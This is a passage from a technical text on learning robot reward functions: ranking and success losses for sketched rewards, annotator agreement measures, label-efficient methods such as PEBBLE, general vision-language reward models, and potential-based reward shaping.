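The Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing two scores apart no matter how large the gap, whereas the ranking loss has no effect once they differ by 0.1. The thresholds leave enough room to meet every requirement. Below the green band, at most five frames can each be sketched more than 0.2 above the last, for example at 0, 0.21, 0.42, 0.63 and 0.84. Their predictions need to span only 0.4 and can use the range from 0 to 0.7.

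The 0.2 threshold also removes some of the drawing errors that Booth and Narayanan found. If an annotator overshoots a rise by 0.1 and then comes back down, this creates no false ordering between the peak and the level after it. The same overshoot is harmful near the green band, because a frame at 0.84 has to score at most 0.7, a frame at 0.86 has to score at least 0.9, and the loss multiplies any error by ten. Annotators therefore need a clear rule for when to enter the band more than they need one for any other height.

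The losses do not rank successful frames against each other, because their sketched values can differ by at most 0.15, which is below the ranking threshold. If annotators draw a neat stack at 1.0 and a crooked one at 0.9, the losses do not train the network to give the neat one a higher reward.

### A worked example

Take three frames from one episode of stacking.

| Frame | What it shows | Sketch | Prediction |
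|---|---|---|---|
| A | The gripper reaches the green block | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | The gripper holds it above the red block | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | The blocks are stacked | 0.90 | 0.80 |

All three pairs differ by more than 0.2 in the sketch, so the ranking loss applies to each.

- For A and B, it is $\max\{0,\; 0.50 - 0.55 + 0.1\} = 0.05$. The order is right but the gap is only half of what the margin requires.
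- For B and C, it is $\max\{0,\; 0.55 - 0.80 + 0.1\} = 0$.
- For A and C, it is $\max\{0,\; 0.50 - 0.80 + 0.1\} = 0$.

The sum is 0.05. A and B add nothing to the success loss because both are below 0.85 in the sketch and below 0.7 in the prediction. Frame C is a success that the network scores at 0.80 instead of 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.1, or 1.0 after weighting. The total is 1.05, nearly all of it from C.

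Training will push C's predicted reward up strongly, and will push A's and B's apart a tenth as strongly. Predictions of 0.48, 0.58 and 0.90 for A, B and C would bring the loss to zero, as would 0.02, 0.15 and 0.95, or 0.55, 0.69 and 0.99. Frame B's predicted reward can therefore end up far from its sketched value of 0.60. This affects how the policy behaves, because the policy is trained on the sizes of the rewards and not just on their order.

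### Why ranking replaced regression

An alternative is regression, which trains the network to match each sketched value, usually by minimising the squared error. Suppose a second person sketches the same three frames at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.95. Both people put the frames in the same order and agree about success, but regression on the two sketches would pull the network towards the averages, 0.20, 0.475 and 0.925, and the error could never reach zero. With the ranking and success losses, the second sketch gives the same total as the first, 1.05, and the same corrections to the network.

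The ranking loss doesn't correct for every difference in scale. A third person who draws in a narrower range might give the frames 0.50, 0.65 and 0.90. A and B then differ by only 0.15, which is too little for the pair to count in the loss, so the network learns nothing from this sketch about which of them is better. Someone who draws the whole sketch of a failed attempt between 0.4 and 0.6 supplies no ranking pairs. Annotators should therefore use most of the available height, even if nobody tells them exactly what each height means.

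In the experiments they report, Cabi and colleagues vary the stored data and the reinforcement learning algorithm but do not compare ranking with regression. They justify ranking by the disagreement they saw between annotators. A study of a horror game gives some indirect support for ranking. Players watched recordings of their own play and traced how tense they had felt, and the researchers compared these curves with the players' skin conductance. According to Yannakakis and colleagues, changes in the curve predicted skin conductance better than its average height did.

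They also describe a comparison of two tools for labelling emotion. With AffectRank, people report only whether an emotion has gone up or down, while with the older FeelTrace they trace its value continuously. AffectRank's labels were more reliable, even when researchers used only the order of the FeelTrace values. Ranking the values in a curve afterwards may therefore be less reliable than asking people about the changes directly. However, FeelTrace users had to keep up with the video, so the difference may be smaller for people who can move back and forth through it.

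### What ties different episodes together

Both frames in a ranking pair come from the same episode, so only the success loss puts different episodes on a common scale. It pushes the reward to 0.9 or above for successful frames and to 0.7 or below for all others. When an episode ends in success, its final rewards should therefore be at least 0.9, with the earlier frames below them in the right order. For an episode that never reaches success, the loss sets only an upper limit of 0.7.

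The loss can be zero even when the network rewards touching a block more than nearly stacking it. For example, in one failed attempt at stacking, the gripper might hover and then touch the green block, and the sketch goes from 0.05 to 0.30. In another, it might carry the block almost onto the red one, and the sketch goes from 0.10 to 0.80. The network could score the first attempt 0.50 and then 0.65, and the second 0.20 and then 0.40. The loss would be zero because the scores rise within each attempt, as the sketches do, and every score is below 0.7.

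Flat sketches constrain the learned reward even less. When an annotator draws a line near 0 over an episode from an unrelated task, no two frames differ by more than 0.2 in sketched value, so the ranking loss never applies. The only remaining requirement is that the frames score at most 0.7. A flat line at 0.8 would have the same effect on the losses as one at 0.

In practice, the network tends to give similar images similar scores, which keeps scores somewhat comparable across episodes. A successful episode contains frames of touching, holding and nearly stacking, in order, and frames from failed attempts that look like them should get similar scores. Likewise, an idle arm in an unrelated episode may resemble the opening of a demonstration. This doesn't help with states that successful episodes never contain, such as a green block wedged in the corner of the basket, and a poor policy is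 likely to reach such states.

It helps to sketch episodes that contain both a failure and a recovery, because then the ranking loss compares the unusual state directly with normal progress. An operator can produce such an episode by taking over from a stuck policy and finishing the task. Another option is to ask people for a few comparisons across episodes. Booth and Narayanan do something similar for ratings of violence in films. They find the stretches where annotators agree that the level is constant, cut out those clips, and ask people which of two clips is more violent. An algorithm then places all the clips on one scale, and straight lines between them complete the curve. In the earlier experiments with a shade of green, this kind of correction raised the correlation with the true signal from 0.906 to 0.967. For a robot, people would compare plateaus from several failed attempts and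 judge which attempt had got further.

### Checking the sketches before relying on them

The simplest check is to have two people sketch the same 20 or 30 episodes without seeing each other's curves. At about a minute per sketch, this adds less than an hour of work. The sample should include failures and runs by trained policies, because almost any two people will draw a rising curve for a clean demonstration, so agreement on those is not very informative.

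Kendall's tau is a suitable measure of agreement on order. Take every pair of frames, count the pairs $C$ that both people put in the same order and the pairs $D$ that they put in opposite orders, and compute

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

The rank correlation between two sketches is 1 if they put the frames in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. With $\mu_s = 0.2$ in the ranking loss, it makes sense to also compute the correlation using only pairs of frames whose values differ by more than 0.2 in both sketches. Those are the pairs where a disagreement would give the network contradictory training examples.

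Booth and Narayanan prefer signed differential agreement, which compares only the direction in which two curves move from one sample to the next. Each step scores 1 if both curves rise, both fall or both stay level, and −1 otherwise, and the measure is the average of these scores. For one pair of simulated curves it is 1.0, while Kendall's tau is −0.38, and they argue that the higher figure matches what people see in the curves.

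Signed differential agreement and Kendall's tau can give different scores for the same two reward sketches. Suppose the arm lifts the block, drops it and lifts it again. One annotator draws 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 at the start and after each event. The other draws 0.4, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. Both curves go up, down and up, so signed differential agreement is 1. But they order two of the six pairs of points differently. The first annotator puts the dropped block above the start and the second lift above the first, and the second annotator does the reverse. Kendall's tau is therefore $(4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$. The ranking loss compares frames from the whole episode, so tau is closer to what training uses. High signed differential agreement with a low tau probably means that the annotators see the same events but disagree about how far a drop should lower the curve, which can be resolved by adding a sentence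 to the instructions.

Agreement about success needs a separate check because success carries ten times the weight and depends on the absolute height of the sketch. This check compares which frames the two people drew inside the green band in each episode. If one person enters the band when the block touches the stack and the other waits until the gripper lets go, they give opposite labels to every frame in between.

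Cabi and colleagues kept about 10% of the sketched episodes to validate the reward network, roughly 120 for stacking and 58 for cloth. The split has to be by episode, because splitting by frame would put near-identical neighbouring frames in both the training and validation sets. Two useful measures on the held-out episodes are the share of pairs of frames the network puts in the right order and the share of frames it places on the right side of the success threshold, each counted separately for demonstrations and policy runs. These are best compared with the agreement between the two annotators. If the annotators order 90% of pairs alike and the network matches one of them on 88%, more sketches of the same kind would improve it little.

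Comparing pairs of frames from the same episode can't reveal the fault in the example of the two failed attempts. One can test for it by asking a person which of two frames from different failed episodes shows more progress, then checking whether the network's scores rank them the same way.

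## Getting by with fewer human judgements

The 2019 stacking task took 1,201 sketches, or roughly ten to twenty hours of drawing, which a laboratory could hardly repeat for each of fifty tasks. Researchers have since reduced the labelling needed by learning from unlabelled recordings, by choosing questions carefully and reusing the answers, and by training one reward model on so many tasks that a new task needs few labels or none. In many of these experiments a computer program gave faultless labels, so people would probably have to give more labels than the number reported.

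### Treating unlabelled recordings as failures

Konyushkova, Żołna and five colleagues, all seven of whom had worked on reward sketching, published *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* in 2020. They used a simulated Jaco arm and four tasks in a basket 20 centimetres square: putting an object into a box, inserting, sliding, and stacking a banana. Each task had about 8,000 recorded episodes of up to 400 steps, and half of these were available for learning the reward. They took labels from the simulator instead of drawing curves, with 1 for a frame where the task was done and 0 for any other frame.

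The researchers labelled the frames of only 16 to 47 successful episodes per task. A reward model trained on these alone was unreliable, and the resulting policies sometimes did worse than plain imitation of demonstrations. The researchers then added the unlabelled episodes and trained the network as if every frame in them were a failure, though many of those episodes had succeeded. The resulting policies still came close to those trained with the simulator's true reward on all four tasks, whereas imitation reached only a third to two thirds of that level.

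The loss shows why the false labels do so little harm. Let $R(s)$ be the network's estimate that frame $s$ shows success, $y$ the simulator's label, $D_E$ the labelled episodes and $D_U$ the unlabelled ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_E}\left[-y \log R(s) - (1-y)\log(1 - R(s))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_U}\left[-\log(1 - R(s))\right].$$

Both terms are averages, so thousands of unlabelled episodes count no more in total than the few labelled ones. Suppose a tenth of the frames in a successful episode show success, and half of the unlabelled episodes succeeded. Then successful frames make up 10% of the first average and 5% of the second. The loss pulls their score towards 1 with a weight of 0.10 and towards 0 with a weight of 0.05, so it is lowest when they score $0.10/(0.10+0.05) \approx 0.67$. It pulls frames that show failure only towards 0. In general, if a share $f$ of the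 unlabelled episodes succeeded, the loss is lowest when successful frames score $1/(1+f)$. This is too low, but it is never below 0.5, so successful frames still rank clearly above failures.

This calculation assumes that the labelled episodes are typical successes and that the network can't tell them apart from the others. With 16 episodes, a large network might memorise those recordings instead of learning what success looks like. The researchers therefore trained the policies partly on recordings that weren't used to train the reward model.

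Using eight times as many labelled episodes hardly changed the model that also used unlabelled data. The model without unlabelled data improved, but seldom caught up.

However, the headline numbers don't include the further 59 to 101 episodes per task that the researchers labelled to choose among reward models with different settings.

| Task | Episodes with frame labels, for training | Successful episodes without frame labels, for the alternative method below | Extra labelled episodes, for choosing a model |
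|---|---|---|---|
| Put into box | 28 | 181 | 89 |
| Insert | 16 | 199 | 101 |
| Slide | 19 | 206 | 76 |
| Stack banana | 47 | 371 | 59 |

The first method therefore actually used 95 to 117 labelled episodes per task. That is still less than a tenth of the number of sketches used for stacking in 2019. But the simulator's labels contained no mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when an annotator marks success half a second early.

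### Labels from the clock

A person may find it easier to collect successful episodes than to label frames. But most of a successful episode shows the task unfinished, and the label doesn't indicate when the task was completed. Konyushkova and colleagues address this with time-guided reward, which uses the same guessed completion time $t_0$ for every episode of a task. Frames up to $t_0$ count as failures, later frames of a successful episode count as successes, and all frames of unlabelled episodes count as failures.

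The guess is wrong for any episode that runs faster or slower than usual, so they refine it. They split the data into halves, A and B, and train a separate reward model on each. Each model then scores the frames in the other half. These scores replace the guesses as labels for a new pair of models, and the cycle repeats. Suppose a slow episode in B still shows the banana in the gripper after $t_0$. Those frames are first labelled as successes, but the model from A was trained on many similar frames labelled as failures, so it gives them low scores. Without the split, a model could memorise the wrong labels it was trained on and reproduce them.

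With 181 to 371 successful episodes per task, this method matched the one that used frame labels. Refinement made more difference to the worst policies than to the best. After a few rounds, reward models with quite different settings all led to good policies, so a poor choice of settings did less harm. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that frame labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 demonstrations but useful with 20 to 50. This applies only to training, since they still used the extra labelled episodes to choose $t_0$ and the final models.

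The exchange is worthwhile if a laboratory already has 200 demonstrations of the task in its store, because the method then takes almost no extra work. If an operator would have to record them by steering the arm, sketching 30 episodes is less work. The recordings in this study also included unusually many successes. The researchers picked about one in 16 of the successful episodes, so the counts in the table imply that some 2,900 to 5,900 of the 8,000 episodes succeeded. A store that holds mostly recordings of other tasks would contain far fewer successes at the task being taught.

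### Keeping old experience useful as the reward changes

The agent in *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) stores all its experience, whereas Christiano and colleagues' agent discarded old behaviour and learned from new behaviour each time its reward model changed. Whenever new answers change *PEBBLE*'s reward model, the model rescores all the stored experience. Without this step, the stored rewards would be inconsistent. The agent might keep learning from a reward of 0.8 that the first model gave a movement, even if the fifth model would give it 0.1. Cabi and colleagues relabelled recordings from other tasks in the same way, but *PEBBLE* repeats the relabelling throughout training.

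PEBBLE also changes the first clips the annotator sees. An agent moves randomly at the start, so clips of its behaviour are hard to choose between. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent receives no human judgements. Instead, it gets a higher reward the further its current state is from the nearest states it has stored. This drives it to try many different movements, so the first questions are about clips that a person can tell apart.

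With 1,400 answers, the method did as well on three simulated walking and running tasks as an agent trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method did not reach the corresponding level even with 2,100 answers. A program gave all of these answers by comparing the true rewards of the two clips.

The researchers also answered questions themselves. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers and a four-legged one to wave a front leg with 200, and each experiment took at most an hour of human time. Christiano and colleagues needed 900 answers for their backflips in 2017. PEBBLE had some advantage in this comparison because the people who built it gave the answers, while the 2017 study used contractors.

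### Choosing the question

An algorithm can also need fewer answers if it selects only pairs whose answers will change the reward model. When the model already predicts the annotator's choice with 99% confidence, asking about that pair will usually waste the annotator's time.

PEBBLE trains three reward models on the same answers and can use them to choose questions in two ways. It can pick pairs of clips where the average predicted preference is close to even, or pairs where the three predictions differ. Suppose that for one pair all three models predict a 50% chance that the person will prefer clip A, and for another they predict 10%, 50% and 90%. Both pairs average 50%, so the first rule treats them alike. The second rule picks the pair with the spread-out predictions, which is often the better choice because when all three models predict 50%, the two clips may in fact be equally good.

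Both rules beat random questions on the four-legged robot but did no better than random on the two simpler bodies. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports similarly mixed results for the disagreement rule on simulated manipulation, where it clearly helped with opening a drawer but made no difference on some other tasks.

The rules have a further problem with real annotators, because the pairs that are hardest for the reward model to rank are often hard for people too. Hejna and Sadigh found that many of the chosen clips looked identical to their annotators and differed only slightly in the robot's joint angles, so they added a button to skip a question and mixed in more random pairs. A simulated annotator computes its answers from the true reward and can separate two clips whose rewards differ by a thousandth, so experiments with simulated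 annotators will tend to overstate the value of active questions.

Sketching avoids part of this difficulty because annotators see a whole episode with its large changes instead of two nearly equal fragments. One could still use disagreement to choose which episodes to sketch.

### Starting from related tasks

Even with carefully chosen questions, PEBBLE needed 25,000 human answers to learn to open a simulated drawer, according to Hejna and Sadigh. At three to five seconds each, that is 21 to 35 hours of answering.

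Their alternative starts from a reward model that has already learned other tasks, on the grounds that opening a window and opening a drawer have much in common. Ordinary pretraining would look for network weights $\psi$ that do well on all the earlier tasks at once. Hejna and Sadigh use an algorithm called MAML, which looks for weights that do well on each task after a small correction:

$$\min_{\psi} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\left(\psi - \alpha \nabla_{\psi} \mathcal{L}(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\right).$$

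Here $D_i$ holds the comparisons for earlier task $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss for comparisons, and $\psi - \alpha\nabla_{\psi}\mathcal{L}$ is the network after one training step on that task, with step size $\alpha$. The pretrained weights need not be right for any task, as long as a few answers are enough to correct them. When a person answers new questions, the method goes back to the pretrained weights and adapts them to all the answers so far, which worked better than continuing from the last version.

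On six simulated tasks that the reward model had not seen, this method needed a twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE. For the drawer task, that would be 1,250 answers, or one to two hours of answering. Almost all the policies succeeded nearly every time. The exception was pressing a button, where the policy did worse than one trained on the true reward.

The saving in comparisons applies only to the new task. Pretraining used ten tasks in 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, and a program generated all 1.5 million comparisons from known rewards. A laboratory with a simulator needs only computing time to do this. A laboratory with only real recordings would need another source of comparisons, and Hejna and Sadigh suggest treating the behaviour of a policy trained for the task as preferable to that of policies trained for other tasks.

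Experience with earlier tasks can also mislead. When the task was to close a door, the pretrained reward favoured grasping the handle first. PEBBLE, which had no such bias, made some progress by slamming the arm into the door.

### What mistakes cost

Four people trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a hidden target with Hejna and Sadigh's method, each giving 48 answers. The policies held up well as long as the person's answers agreed with the true reward at least 75% of the time, and below that they got worse. Four users on one simple task can't fix the threshold precisely, but a loss of that order is what one would expect. An answer that is always right carries at most one bit of information. If a share $\epsilon$ of the answers is wrong at random, this falls to

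$$1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon).$$

The formula gives 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10% and 0.19 bits at 25%. An annotator who is right three times out of four therefore has to answer about five questions to provide as much information as an annotator who makes no errors provides with a single answer.

Real mistakes follow patterns, though, and the benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) builds some of these patterns into simulated annotators. Some annotators choose with some noise, some give the wrong answer at a fixed rate, and some remember mainly the end of a clip. The last kind weights the reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps by $\gamma^{H-t}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten steps, the first step counts only 39% as much as the last. An agent that fumbles the grasp and recovers would look better to this annotator than one that grasps cleanly and ends a little less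 well. In a sketch, the annotator gives the fumble its own height, so there is less to remember.

Hejna and Sadigh also tested their method on a real Franka arm, but they trained the policies in simulation, where programs answered the questions instead of people. When reaching for a target, the arm stopped on average about 6 centimetres away, compared with 10 to 13 centimetres for PEBBLE. The 6-centimetre average is still outside the 2.5 centimetres that the researchers defined as success.

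### RoboReward: one score for a finished attempt

Pretraining a reward model on ten tasks removes the need for most of the human judgements on an eleventh. The general reward models of 2026 extend this idea by starting from vision-language models and training on tens of thousands to a million robot recordings. Users can then specify a new task in a sentence.

The main obstacle is that public robot data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A network trained only on successes can fit its training data by giving everything a high score. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates failure examples from successful ones in two ways.

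One way to get examples of failure and partial progress from a video of a success is to change the instruction. Suppose the video shows a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove. A vision-language model describes the video in detail, and a language model then writes instructions that the video fulfils only partly or not at all. The video counts as a complete failure for "Clean the pot on the stove", but as partial progress for "Place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did handle the pepper. The other way is to keep the instruction and cut the video off early, in the middle or late, before the task is finished.

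Each example gets a score from 1 to 5 for the state at the end:

- 1 if nothing relevant to the goal has changed
- 2 for a small but insufficient change
- 3 for good progress that misses major requirements
- 4 if a single minor requirement is missing
- 5 if everything is right

A vision-language model checks each invented example against this scale and rejects those that don't fit. The remaining examples, together with real attempts that people had scored in an earlier project, make up the 45,072 training examples. People checked the 2,831 test examples but not the training examples. Both kinds of invented failure were necessary, since a smaller version of the model made much larger errors on the test set without them.

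Lee and colleagues then used the larger version to train a real arm on two new tasks, with one score at the end of each attempt. They repeated the training with a person judging whether each attempt had succeeded, and again with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for reasoning about robots. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
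|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward closed most of the gap without any judgements about either task. But the human rewards gave better policies and also took little effort. Training lasted 6,000 steps in attempts of at most 70 steps, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts, each with a yes or a no. The judging itself would take a few minutes. The reward model's practical advantage is that nobody has to watch every attempt, which matters more when training runs for days or on many robots.

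### Robometer: progress at every frame, and comparisons

A single score at the end of an attempt doesn't show which part went wrong. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train a model that estimates progress and success at every frame. It can also predict which of two videos shows the task done better.

Its training set holds over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The progress labels are calculated from elapsed time. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label $t/T$, so the halfway frame counts as 50% done. Because some operators kept recording after finishing the task, the researchers looked at ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended.

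Failed attempts can't get their labels this way, since an attempt that ends with the block on the floor has not reached 100%. Earlier models mostly left such recordings out. Robometer learns from them by training to predict that a successful attempt is better than a failed one at the same task. This requires no progress number for the failed attempt, and people don't have to make the comparisons, because they follow from which attempts succeeded.

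Two further kinds of pair need no failed attempts. The first kind pairs a video that matches the instruction with one that doesn't, and the mismatched video gets a progress label of 0 at every frame. In the second kind, a successful video plays forward for a while and then backward, so the robot appears to undo its work and the progress labels fall. All videos shown to the model have eight frames, so it can't use length as a sign of quality.

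In tests, comparisons improved the model's ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts even when the data contained no real failures, and adding real failures improved it further.

On a real robot arm, a policy that initially succeeded in 20% of trials reached 85% after at most 45 minutes of training with Robometer's rewards, and 55% with those of the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, Robometer's rewards raised the policy's success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward's left it at 20%, partly because RoboReward often gave the highest reward for picking up the wrong object. Robometer also determined when each attempt was over, so people only had to put the objects back.

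Each of these percentages comes from 20 trials, and Robometer's own developers ran the comparison. They also list things their model can't judge well, such as how firmly the gripper holds an object, failures unlike those in the training data, and events in long tasks that no longer appear in the sampled frames.

### When elapsed time is not progress

Elapsed time, $t/T$, is a poor label for progress when a demonstration includes a setback. If a robot drops a block halfway through, picks it up again and finishes, the label keeps rising during the drop, whereas a person would lower the curve. Rewound videos only partly correct this, because a falling block looks quite different from a lifting motion in reverse.

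Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, rely even more heavily on elapsed time. They take 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording in 24 collections and label them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. They train three separate reward models from one vision-language model: one for progress, one for completion, and one that predicts which of two frames is closer to the goal. In simulation, the progress model raised a policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, close to the 60.7% achieved with the simulator's own reward. This is weak evidence, because they trained only one policy per condition and its results varied by two to three points between test runs. Adding the three rewards together worked less well than using any one of them alone.

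Their tests on real robots are more convincing. For each of four tasks, they collected 60 attempts, kept the parts that the progress model scored highly, and trained the policy to imitate them. Success rose on every task, for example from 47% to 62% for opening a drawer and from 8% to 88% for pulling a tissue out of its box. Scoring the same attempts with the original vision-language model instead raised the tissue policy's success to 95% but lowered the drawer policy's to 18%.

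Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, replace the clock with the steps of the task. A large vision-language model divides each recording into subtasks such as grasping and placing. Each of the $K$ subtasks then gets a share of the total progress in proportion to

$$w_k = \text{clip}\left(\frac{K d_k}{T},\; 0.75,\; 1.25\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the number of frames in subtask $k$, $T$ is the number in the whole recording, and the clip function keeps the value between 0.75 and 1.25. Within a subtask, progress rises in proportion to how much the picture changes.

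Suppose a robot needs 150 frames to grasp a bowl, because it keeps missing, and 50 frames to place it. The formula gives 1.5 for grasping, clipped to 1.25, and 0.5 for placing, clipped to 0.75. When the robot finally grasps the bowl, the task is labelled $1.25/2 = 62.5\%$ done, although 75% of the time has passed. The label still rises during the failed grasps, because the picture changes while the arm moves. This is closer to what a person would draw, but the label still never falls during a recording.

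The data cover 400,000 recordings with 60 million annotated frames. The resulting model, ProcVLM, first works out in words which steps remain and then estimates progress. Feng and colleagues used the model to train a real arm to stack bowls from 50 imperfect demonstrations. Early in training, the policy's score for full and partial successes was 62.5%, compared with 37.5% for ordinary imitation. Later, the scores were 83.3% and 70.8%.

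| Model | Training data | Where the labels come from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 45,072 videos with instructions | A five-point scale, applied mostly by other models | One score for the whole attempt |
| Robometer | Over a million recordings | Elapsed time in successful attempts, and automatic comparisons | Progress and success at each frame, or the better of two videos |
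| Large Reward Models | 11 frames per recording, from 24 collections | Elapsed time | Progress, completion or the better of two frames, from separate models |
| ProcVLM | 400,000 recordings | Subtasks found by a vision-language model, and visual change | The remaining steps and a progress score |

### What a new task still needs from a person

At a minimum, someone has to write the instruction and tidy up between attempts. That has been enough for some tasks, as with Robometer's 85% result, but others have needed a few labels too. For two simulated two-arm tasks, Feng and colleagues had people mark the stages in two of 50 demonstrations before using ProcVLM as a reward. On recordings of real robots, one successful demonstration per task made ProcVLM much better at recognising success, and one example of each type of failure improved it a little further. Robometer gained almost nothing from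 the same examples, so a few labels help only if the model can adapt to them.

Someone also has to check whether the model's scores can be trusted on the task at hand. On all four of their tasks, Konyushkova and colleagues used more episodes with frame labels to choose a reward model than to train one. A general model removes the need for training labels, but people still have to label episodes to check its scores.

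An instruction also leaves open some questions that a sketch would settle. "Stack the green block on the red one" does not specify whether the task is done when the blocks touch or only when the gripper lets go. A sketch does, because the curve enters the green band at one of those moments. The instruction also leaves unclear how bad it is to drop a block, and whether a robot that has pushed the red block into a corner is worse off than one that hasn't started. The annotator shows this by how far the curve falls.

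General models fill such gaps based on their training data, and the results can be debatable. In an example from RoboReward, the robot is told to put the pepper on the shelf, and putting it in the pot counts as partial progress because the robot moved the right object. Someone who wanted the pepper kept fresh would rate that lower than leaving it untouched. ProcVLM allocates progress according to the number and duration of the steps, although the last centimetre of plugging in a USB key may be harder than everything before it.

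A longer instruction could state some of this, but people often don't know what will go wrong until they have watched the robot do it. Sketching makes them watch, so they can judge an unexpected state when it appears. This suggests letting a general model score most of the recordings and having people sketch the episodes where its scores look wrong. So far the evidence for this approach is indirect, since ProcVLM was adapted with marked stages and example attempts, not with sketched curves.

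## Deciding how the policy is paid for progress

Researchers must still choose how to reward the policy for progress, whether the progress score comes from sketches or a general model. Cabi and colleagues used the predicted progress itself as the reward at every step, which can give the policy more reward for holding a block than for stacking it.

### Reward and value

A reward is what one moment is worth in itself. A value is what a policy $\pi$ can expect to collect from that moment onwards:

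$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right].$$

If only a finished stack is rewarded, an arm holding the green block above the red one gets a reward of 0. The value of that state is still high, because a stack will probably follow. A person sketching the episode draws the curve high at that point for much the same reason, so a sketch resembles a value more than a reward.

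If the rewards are really values, adding them up counts the same future success at every step. For example, an arm that hovers for 100 steps without completing a stack is still rewarded for that stack at each step.

There are four main ways to turn a progress score $\Phi(s)$ into a reward:

- The policy earns the level $\Phi(s)$ at every step, as in 2019.
- It earns only the change, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, when it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Cao and colleagues reward short sequences of actions with a discounted sum of such changes.
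- It earns 1 for success and nothing for progress, which gives it little to learn from until it first succeeds.
- It earns the success reward plus an extra term based on progress, known as shaping.

A reward based on changes in progress must be negative for losses as well as positive for gains. Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper that introduced the standard form of shaping. The researchers rewarded the learner for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

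### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to any reward function without changing which policies are optimal. The function $\Phi$, called the potential, can be anything. Apart from rescaling the reward, this is the only kind of change that is safe in general. Any other may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task.

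The reason is that almost everything cancels. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The policy cannot affect $\Phi(s_0)$, but it can affect $\Phi(s_N)$ because its actions determine where the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore requires the potential to be zero in whatever state an episode stops, including when time runs out. A state where one episode stops keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

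Grześ gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first gives $100 + 10\gamma$ and entering the second gives $1000\gamma$, so the second gives a higher total whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.10. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero, but this does not solve the problem because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the sum.

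Both versions are in use. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds learned progress to a reward for completing the task and sets the potential to zero in terminal states. *AtomicRL* (2026) sets the shaping reward to zero on the last step, including at time-outs, a fix that Grześ found insufficient. It also gradually lowers the weight on shaping during training, which should reduce any distortion.

If the final potential is zero, the guarantee holds even if the progress model is wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to use a vision-language model's judgements as the potential. The guarantee also holds if the potential changes during training, so researchers can keep improving the progress model. A bad potential can still slow learning. The ideal potential, as Klassen points out, is the optimal value function, so a progress score is a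 natural candidate.

### Holding or stacking

Suppose the network scores a dropped block at 0.2 and a stacked one at 0.9. The training loss for sketches is then zero for any score $h$ from 0.3 to 0.7 for a held block, but the policy could behave quite differently depending on the value of $h$.

Now let the arm hold the block with $n$ steps left. It has one attempt, which succeeds with probability $p$, and the result lasts until the end of the episode. If the policy earns the progress level at every step, holding brings $nh$ and an attempt brings $n[0.9p + 0.2(1-p)]$ on average. The attempt is better when

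$$p > \frac{h - 0.2}{0.7}.$$

The threshold success rate is 14% for a held score of 0.3, 43% for 0.5 and 71% for 0.7. An arm that succeeds half the time is above the first two thresholds but below the third, so two networks that both fit the sketches perfectly can lead it to learn opposite behaviour.

The table compares the alternatives with no discounting and a success reward of 1. The last column gives the chance of success above which an attempt is worthwhile, for $h$ from 0.3 to 0.7.

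| Source of reward | Hold to the end | Stack | Drop | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress level at every step | $nh$ | $0.9n$ | $0.2n$ | 14% to 71% |
| Changes in progress | $0$ | $0.9 - h$ | $0.2 - h$ | 14% to 71% |
| Success | $0$ | $1$ | $0$ | 0% |
| Success and shaping, final potential zero | $-h$ | $1 - h$ | $-h$ | 0% |
| Success and shaping, final potential as predicted | $0$ | $1.9 - h$ | $0.2 - h$ | 6% to 29% |

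Rewarding changes doesn't help here because the sum of the changes is the last score minus the first. With a success reward, any attempt with some chance of success is better than holding, and proper shaping doesn't change that. If the programmer forgets to set the final potential to zero, part of the distortion comes back.

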